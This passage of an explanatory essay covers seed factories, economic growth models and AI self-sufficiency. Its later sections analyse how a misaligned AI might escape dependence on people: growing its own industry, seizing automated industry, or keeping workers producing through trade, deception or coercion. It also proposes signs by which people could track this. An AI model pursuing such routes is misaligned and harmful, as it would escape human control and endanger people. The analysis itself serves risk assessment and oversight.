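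Some equipment cannot be scaled down. Suppose an economy needs at least one $20 billion chip factory, and chipmaking accounts for an illustrative 1 percent of its capital. The economy would need $2 trillion of capital in total to keep the factory busy. A model of the whole economy is therefore a poor guide to a 100-tonne seed. Importing chips would remove the need for the factory.

### The weak-links objection

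Many economists expect AI to have a much smaller effect on growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to "weak links," or production bottlenecks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) turns this idea into a model in which tasks only people can do hold back everything else.

Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, as frames and wheels do in a bicycle. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of total costs, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

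(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti attribute about a third of the economy to cognitive labor, and even making that labor infinitely productive would raise output by less than 20 percent.

They also simulated how automation might develop over time. If AI follows past trends, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. A later version, in Jones's slides for the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), gives 13 percent. In the faster case, simulated income becomes infinite by about 2060 if machines can eventually do every task.

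This model also produces explosive growth, but only after machines have taken over the last essential tasks. Jones's working paper, with the same title as the talk, argues that the need to automate the vast majority of weak links delays the large gains. Binder instead starts from full automation and calculates what happens next, so his result can't show when rapid growth will begin or whether full automation will ever happen.

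Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that robots will match typical human workers around the end of this decade, and that the economy will grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It argues that the elasticity of substitution will stop mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labor. The prediction assumes that AI's rapid progress in cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones, and that ordinary engineering will solve the remaining hardware problems.

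Machines might also learn to do nearly every task. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of people. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, automating 95 percent of tasks multiplies output by only about 3.6, but the formula holds fixed the amount of work people do on the remaining tasks. If 20 times as many people did that work equally well, their model would multiply output by another 20, or about 72 in total.

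Growing 20-fold takes 4.3 doublings, or about five years at 1.2 years per doubling. Engineers and AI would have that long to automate the last tasks before labor ran short again. Binder's answer is weaker if those tasks need rare skills, since a retrained cashier may need years to become a good electrician.

The kinds of tasks still left to people also matter. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people might do for decades include caring for a confused patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sports and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, a self-expanding industry needs only the electrical work. Binder measures physical output, whereas Jones and Tonetti measure income, which includes services such as care and teaching. Steel and machine production could therefore double every year or two while average incomes rose much more slowly.

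A missing vitamin, meaning a part that a seed factory cannot make itself, is the strictest kind of weak link because no amount of another input can replace it. For example, a factory that cannot get motor controllers cannot make up for them with more steel.

### How many doublings a seed needs

The number of doublings between a seed and its target size is

n = log₂(target/seed)

A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings (log₂ 1,000,000), so the total time depends mainly on how long each doubling takes. The machine figures below are design estimates or model results, and the last column assumes that growth never slows.

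| System | Doubling time | What limits it | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 lunar factory | 2 years | Processing soil and making parts, in sunlight only | 40 years |
| Autofac | 5 weeks | Machining, then imports and power | 1.9 years |
| Automated economy, reinvesting everything | 1.2 years | Making machinery and buildings | 23 years |
| Same economy, with consumption | 2.2 years | The share left to reinvest | 43 years |
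| Lightweight solar power | 16 days | Energy to make panels, lines and factories | 11 months |
| Rats | 6 weeks | Pregnancy and growing to maturity | 2.3 years |
| Fruit flies | Days | Development from egg to adult | Weeks to months |
| Bacteria | Hours | Making proteins and other cell parts | Days |

The times for the lunar factory and the Autofac are not directly comparable, because the Autofac's first doublings would start from castings and finished electronics instead of soil.

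Complex living things can copy themselves much faster than industry does. Forethought chose fruit flies and rats for comparison because they have brains, which might let them do more complicated work than bacteria can. It treats a doubling time of days or weeks as a reasonable limit for how fast robots might eventually double. But rats eat food that other organisms have already made, so their doubling time leaves out the time needed to produce it. Some algae and photosynthetic bacteria are a fairer comparison because they can double every few hours using sunlight and simple nutrients, though they do not have to smelt steel, build a power grid or make chips as industry does.

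A seed a thousandth as large needs only about ten more doublings to reach the same size. Those doublings would take less than a year at five weeks each, but 12 years at 1.2 years each. A very small seed is therefore practical only if it copies itself quickly, and small plants may copy themselves slowly.

By this formula, steady doubling would quickly run into the planet's limits. Forethought calculates that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used 100 watts, like a human body. Reaching that number from 100,000 robots would be a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings.

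Existing industry can shorten the process by contributing new equipment every year. Suppose it invests a fraction s of yearly output in an automated sector that grows at rate g, and that capital is worth c years of output. The automated sector matches the original economy after

t = ln(1 + gc/s)/g years

With g at 0.59 and c at 3, catching up takes about 4.5 years if the economy invests 13 percent of its output, and about 13 years if it invests only 0.1 percent. A single $10 million seed in a $30 trillion economy would need 23 doublings to catch up, which would take 27 years even if it could grow as fast as full-size industry.

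## Whether a misaligned AI would need a seed factory

A factory on the Moon has to grow from whatever its builders can land there. On Earth, mines, power stations and chip factories are already running, and a small seed could take decades to catch up with them even if it grew as fast as full-size industry.

AI safety researchers care about seed factories because a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might use one to become less dependent on people. If it needed people to supply its electricity and replace its chips, it would have a reason to keep them alive, and they would have some power over it. It could try to meet its physical needs by growing its own industry from a small seed, by taking over industry that people had already automated, or by keeping people at work through trade, deception or coercion. It might also combine these, relying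 first on people and later on robots.

### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) defines self-sufficient AI systems as ones that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if everyone on Earth died tomorrow. The term covers a whole population of AI systems along with its chips, power stations, factories and robots. Such a population would have full closure of labor, parts, materials, energy and control, but it could be as large as today's industry.

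Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, describes the work involved in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Robots would have to repair the power grid and data centers just to keep existing AI systems running. To multiply, the AI systems might first compress themselves so more copies fit on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power stations.

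Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI systems could run every power station but people still did all the maintenance, the AI systems would lack the robots to replace those people, and might not be able to build enough before the grid failed. Cotra expects companies to close this gap within a couple of years, because they would profit from automating their own production. She also expects a confusing period when a few people still do odd jobs and nobody knows whether the AI systems could replace them.

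In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra defined three thresholds that any sector of the economy might cross. Y is the sector's output when people and AI both work in it, N is its output with no people, and M is its output with no AI.

| Threshold | Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI can produce at least something alone | N > 0 |
| Parity | Losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people | N > M |
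| Supremacy | Output rises when the people leave | N > Y |

Cotra uses farming to show how far ordinary machines are from the first threshold. Yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without tractors and harvesters, but they would fall by 100 percent without people, because the machines would sit idle. Chess programs have reached supremacy, since a person can only slow a strong one down.

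She applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, fabs, the companies that equip them, and power stations. She expected research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. She argues that AI systems that good at research would probably learn physical skills quickly, so the main delay in production would be getting enough robots and other machines.

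### Why killing everyone could doom the AI

In 2022 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. Its electricity comes from a grid that people run and repair. Its graphics chips last about five to seven years. Only a few companies can do each step of making new ones, and much of what those companies know is in their engineers' heads.

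A very capable AI might work out how to do all this alone. But it could not be sure without trying, and AI Impacts argues that an AI practicing chipmaking would be much easier to notice than one hiding its goals. The argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, since an AI without them would have no reason to care whether it survives. AI Impacts accepts that a reckless AI might still kill everyone and itself. One commenter complained that the article never considers how the AI might try to solve these problems, and so overlooks obvious partial solutions.

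The argument gives a careful AI a good reason to wait, but only until AI is self-sufficient, so the wait protects people only temporarily. An AI that overestimated its own skills could also act too early.

It also leaves open the possibility that AI takes control and keeps people alive. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while still depending on people for important physical work. They would need to be self-sufficient only to survive without people.

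The amount of production needed for survival depends on how long chips last. If the average chip lasts L years, AI systems have to replace a fraction 1/L of their chips every year, which is about 17 percent at six years and 3 percent at 30 years. If fabs could make 5 percent of the existing stock each year without people, they would meet Cotra's adequacy threshold, but the AI population would still shrink if its chips lasted six years and would grow only if they lasted longer, such as 30 years.

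### Growing from a small seed

To grow its own industry, a misaligned AI would need a starting set of machines, a supply of the parts those machines could not make ("vitamins"), and years without anyone stopping it. There is little evidence from projects so far that this plan would work. No machine has made a complete working copy of itself from raw materials, and most of the designs, including Feynman's Autofac, need chips from outside.

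A seed factory that has to buy parts from ordinary industry still depends on that industry. While the rest of the economy is running, an AI with money could also usually get a machine faster by buying it than by growing a factory to make it.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a better case for a small seed, in a thought experiment that begins after everyone has died. One AI, as capable as John von Neumann, runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two crude robots. The robots collect another chip and panel so the AI can start a second copy of itself, and they build more robots from salvaged parts. Byrnes points out that solar panels can work for 30 years, and that an AI would take great care of chips it could not replace. Students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can already make coffee and cook a meal when a person controls them remotely.

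The AI would find chips in every house and hundreds of millions more in data centers, so it could spend a long time learning to make its own. Byrnes also thinks that it could use a much simpler supply chain than today's, because companies have designed theirs to be cheap rather than simple. For example, it could fill huge warehouses with slow electron-beam machines instead of building EUV machines.

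Relying on salvage is almost von Neumann's picture of a machine in a sea of spare parts. Until they wore out, salvaged parts would serve as the "vitamins", the components a seed can't make itself, that every other seed has to import. The table assumes a stock of 100 million chips and shows how many would still work.

| Time since production stopped | Half of the chips fail every 5 years | Half fail every 20 years |
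|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 25 million | 71 million |
| 50 years | 98,000 | 18 million |
| 100 years | 95 | 3 million |

The five-year column roughly matches the lifetime AI Impacts gives. The 20-year column is closer to Byrnes's view and more plausible for chips that stay cool or sit unused in a warehouse. The AI would have a few decades to restart production with the five-year lifetime and more than a century with the 20-year lifetime.

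One critic replied that the grid would fail within days, leaving the AI without power long before it could rebuild anything. The critic also argued that robots and chips depend on long supply chains, and guessed that AI systems cut off from modern industry would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to recover. Byrnes pointed out that he had given his AI a solar panel so that it would not need the grid. The critic then agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully slowly.

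The scenario still has two weak points. It assumes that one chip can run an AI as capable as a brilliant person, whereas today's leading models usually run on several linked accelerators. Starting with two robots is also risky, because each has to be able to repair the other. If a robot runs for M hours on average between breakdowns and takes R hours to repair, and breakdowns happen at random, the average time until both are broken is

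M²/(2R) + 3M/2

If M is 100 hours and R is 10, this comes to 650 hours, or about four weeks. The AI would have to build more robots quickly or begin with many in different places, which is what Byrnes expects in practice.

His argument makes it unsafe to assume that an AI could not survive everyone's death. It is weaker evidence that a small seed could rebuild industry from nothing, because the robots could use what a complete industry had left behind, such as warehouses full of motors, and a lunar factory would have no such supplies.

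A seed might also be microscopic. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra suggests superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Forethought likewise expects an industrial explosion to end with very small machines, because smaller things are faster to build. Bacteria already copy themselves, so such machines are physically possible. But an AI would need many experiments to design one that could also make chips or power stations, and Lee thinks this could take decades.

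### Taking over automated industry

If people automated every mine, factory and power station, a misaligned AI would not need a seed factory. It would instead need control of the machines, enough robots to repair everything, and all the knowledge that workers use. Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about when, or whether, people will automate this much.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in January 2026 she wrote that it might arrive within five. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, has a median estimate of 50 years. He sees less than a 10 percent chance that it arrives within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never does.

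Lee's main reason is that robots have repeatedly spread more slowly than their early performance suggested. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where sidewalk robots made by the company Starship delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but most places still don't have its robots. Waymo's self-driving software could handle about 99 percent of situations a decade ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to handle nearly all the rest.

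### Robot bodies and robot brains

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because of their software. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also a long way behind. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, summarized the roboticist Rodney Brooks as arguing that engineers don't even have sensors that could collect the right training data. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars do with radar.

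Results reported in October 2026 support Cotra on the importance of software. Williams's *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) reports that roboticists were surprised that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, could directly control a robot arm. But the model paused for seconds between movements, which is too slow for most jobs.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better when the company XDOF tested both models on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. The average success rate rose from 19.6 to 41.2 percent in two months, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The new model could also tie a knot and unfold a T-shirt. No model had unfolded the shirt in 143 earlier valid attempts.

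Also in November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practiced a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, including every attempt at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model had any laundry in the washing machine at the end of an attempt.

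Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest robot-control model on 10 November. Humanoid robots using the model sorted metal brackets at two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Germany and Hungary. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the robots succeeded 96 percent of the time, but that Google did not disclose how many attempts they made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the production line ran.

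| Test in autumn 2026 | Robot | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting brackets in car factories | Real humanoid | 96% |
| Ten household and light industrial tasks | Simulated humanoid | 61% |
| 16 tasks using two arms | Real arms | 41% |

Even 96 percent is low for a factory. If it means that one part in 25 went wrong, a robot sorting 100 parts an hour would make four mistakes an hour that someone would have to correct. Robot hands are also still a problem. Maintenance requires both unscrewing parts and screwing them in, but Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that with the previous model, a robot succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in.

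### Repair and spare parts

Lee's other doubt about robots is that they break. A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week to replace a worn-out elbow motor would not be worth buying.

Lee adds that if an AI needed only a thousand robots, it could keep repairing or replacing them, so frequent breakdowns would matter much less. Even with ten million robots, the repair labor might be manageable. If each robot broke down once a week and another robot took eight hours to fix it, repairs would take about 5 percent of the robots' time (8/168).

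Spare parts would be a bigger problem. Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, identifies the main bottleneck as precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If ten million robots each broke down once a week, and each breakdown used up one planetary reducer, a type used in the thighs, they would need 520 million a year. The world makes about 3 million a year. Even if all of those went to repairs, each robot could replace only one about every three years.

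Building the robots would take time too. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most of the robots were for research and marketing rather than useful work. The existing supply of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If useful robots caused a surge in demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030.

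That estimate leaves out robots that help to build other robots, which could speed up production after the first few million. It also assumes that ordinary managers and workers run the factories, so better planning by AI could speed up production further. Robot production therefore does not rule out Cotra's ten-year forecast, but it leaves little time for delay, because the forecast also requires fabs, mines and power stations to automate at the same time.

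### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what people know from practice and have never fully written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a certain defect.

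Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because automating those jobs is profitable. She also thinks AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do a job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Thwaites's attempt to smelt iron supports both sides. He failed because the books did not tell him enough, but he thought he would have succeeded after a few more attempts. Trial and error is much slower in a modern fab, since a wafer can take months to go through all the steps, and a change at one step may cause a defect hundreds of steps later. If each round took three months, an AI could complete only four rounds a year, however fast it could think. But it could test many changes in each round, and sensors would record details that workers never noticed. Lee's estimate of decades may be too pessimistic for an AI that has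 already worked in the fab, but it is more plausible for one that has only read about it.

How much companies will pay to automate fabs is also uncertain. Collier suggested that the profits would be huge, and Cotra agreed, because demand for AI chips already exceeds what the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can supply. Lee pointed out that fabs have probably automated most of their routine work already. The remaining workers mostly fix machines, and their rare knowledge, rather than their number, may limit how fast companies can build more fabs.

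### The last one percent

The best objection to this route is that automation may stop just short of being complete. Lee expects companies to keep using specialized machines, such as robots bolted to a factory floor, and to hire people for the 1 to 5 percent of the work that the machines can't do. This would be cheaper than replacing everyone with humanoid robots, and companies could still expand production as much as they liked.

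Suppose AI currently depends on the work of 30 million people. If machines took over 99 percent of that work, AI would still need 300,000 people. If the industry then grew tenfold using the same methods, it would need 3 million. AI can therefore be far from self-sufficient even when machines do almost all of the work, and growth can increase the number of people it needs.

Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will do the leftover jobs. She compares this to software, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess separately, and later trained one kind of model to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions. General-purpose robots would also remove the need for a separate training program for every obscure part in the supply chain. But Lee's point is also about cost. A company may keep hiring an electrician for rare repairs that a robot could do, as long as the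 electrician is cheaper.

A misaligned AI would also have to gain control of the automated machines. Different companies would own them and might use different AI systems, which might not share the same goals. But the more of the work AI did, the harder it would be for the owners to switch it off without stopping their own factories.

### Keeping people at work

An AI that could not replace human workers could try to get them to work for it. It would have to be good at planning and giving instructions, and enough people would have to cooperate because they were paid, deceived or afraid. This would not require new robots, so it could become possible years before the other routes.

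Forethought calls the peaceful version AI-directed human labor, and expects it to come before fully automated factories because it requires progress only in thinking, not in robotics. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, or perhaps just use their phones, and AI would watch and advise them as they worked. It would also organize whole factories better and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that these changes, along with more people doing manual work, would increase output tenfold. If each gain were only half as large, output would rise 4.5-fold (1.5 × 2 × 1.5).

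Earlier projects show that good instructions can replace some expertise. James Slate built Open Source Ecology's brick press from downloaded plans, without speaking to the designers. Coercion has a worse record. China's backyard furnaces, for example, produced poor iron. An AI would be a far better teacher than the officials behind that campaign, but frightened or resentful workers might still do poor work or commit sabotage.

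The number of workers matters because a small group is easier to bribe, deceive or threaten. Cotra asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces could sustain a population of AI systems. She later explained that she was imagining millions of robots, with thousands of people doing only the remaining jobs. Lee thought tens of millions of people was more realistic, though he was unsure of the exact figure. His examples of their work included mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and connecting cables in crawl spaces. The jobs are also spread around the world, so if a mine in Chile needs a person for one task, someone has to be in Chile.

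Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today, and Lee agreed. Having AI direct their work would not by itself reduce that number to thousands. Forethought estimates that better workers and better-run firms together raise output per worker sixfold, and that the rest of the increase comes from adding workers. Starting from 30 million people, a sixfold improvement would still leave 5 million. Getting to 3,000 would require a 10,000-fold improvement, most of which would have to come from robots.

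The main objection is that people could refuse. Lee hopes that they would not put up with an AI that told them exactly what to do all day, and AI Impacts argues that persuading or enslaving all the necessary people, in many countries, would be much harder than controlling a small group. This argument is strong against open coercion but weaker against trade, because a miner in Chile can supply a data center without knowing or caring who runs it. People are already paid ordinary wages to do nearly all the work that AI depends on, so a misaligned AI might only have to make sure they continued.

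Such an AI would still be vulnerable, because people who discovered what it was doing could stop delivering fuel, chips or spare parts, and it could not quickly get them another way. It might therefore encourage companies to automate and keep people working only until it had enough robots. In that case, it would not need a seed factory either to gain control or to survive alone afterward, because people would have built the industry for it.

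### Signs that AI needs fewer people

The most direct measure is the number of people AI depends on. Cotra wants researchers to map everything needed to make and run AI, from power stations to TSMC's fabs, and record which tasks people do and which machines do. They could then estimate how many people could disappear without affecting the AI systems, and update the estimate every year. If the number of people AI needs fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, it would be much more plausible that an AI could control all of them.

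Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular. Specialized machines can do 99 percent of a job and still need a person beside them, so he sees rapid growth in humanoids as a better sign that the last jobs are disappearing. He would track their number, cost and ease of repair. He would count even robots with poor hands if they were cheap and reliable, because engineers could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would count any kind of automation and also track the quality of robot hands.

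Some of these signs are already changing quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot-control benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has some interest in making the subject seem urgent, but XDOF's results show a similar trend. Both measure success at short tasks. Time between breakdowns, and the share of repairs that robots make to other robots, would be better evidence of whether machines could keep an industry running.

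Large orders for precision reducers would also give early warning, since manufacturers would need the reducers before they could build millions of humanoid robots. In fabs, the clearest sign would be a shrinking maintenance staff, because machines already do most of the routine work.

These measures could still miss the moment when AI first becomes able to run a factory alone, however badly. Cotra says in Planned Obsolescence that it will be hard to tell when AI reaches adequacy in research, because nobody would hand the work over to AI that was barely good enough. The same is probably true of factories. A company could find out by keeping everyone out of a power station or an old fab for a month, with staff ready to step in, and measuring how far output fell. A month would be too short to test whether robots could replace worn-out equipment, so the test would have to be made longer as the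 robots improved.
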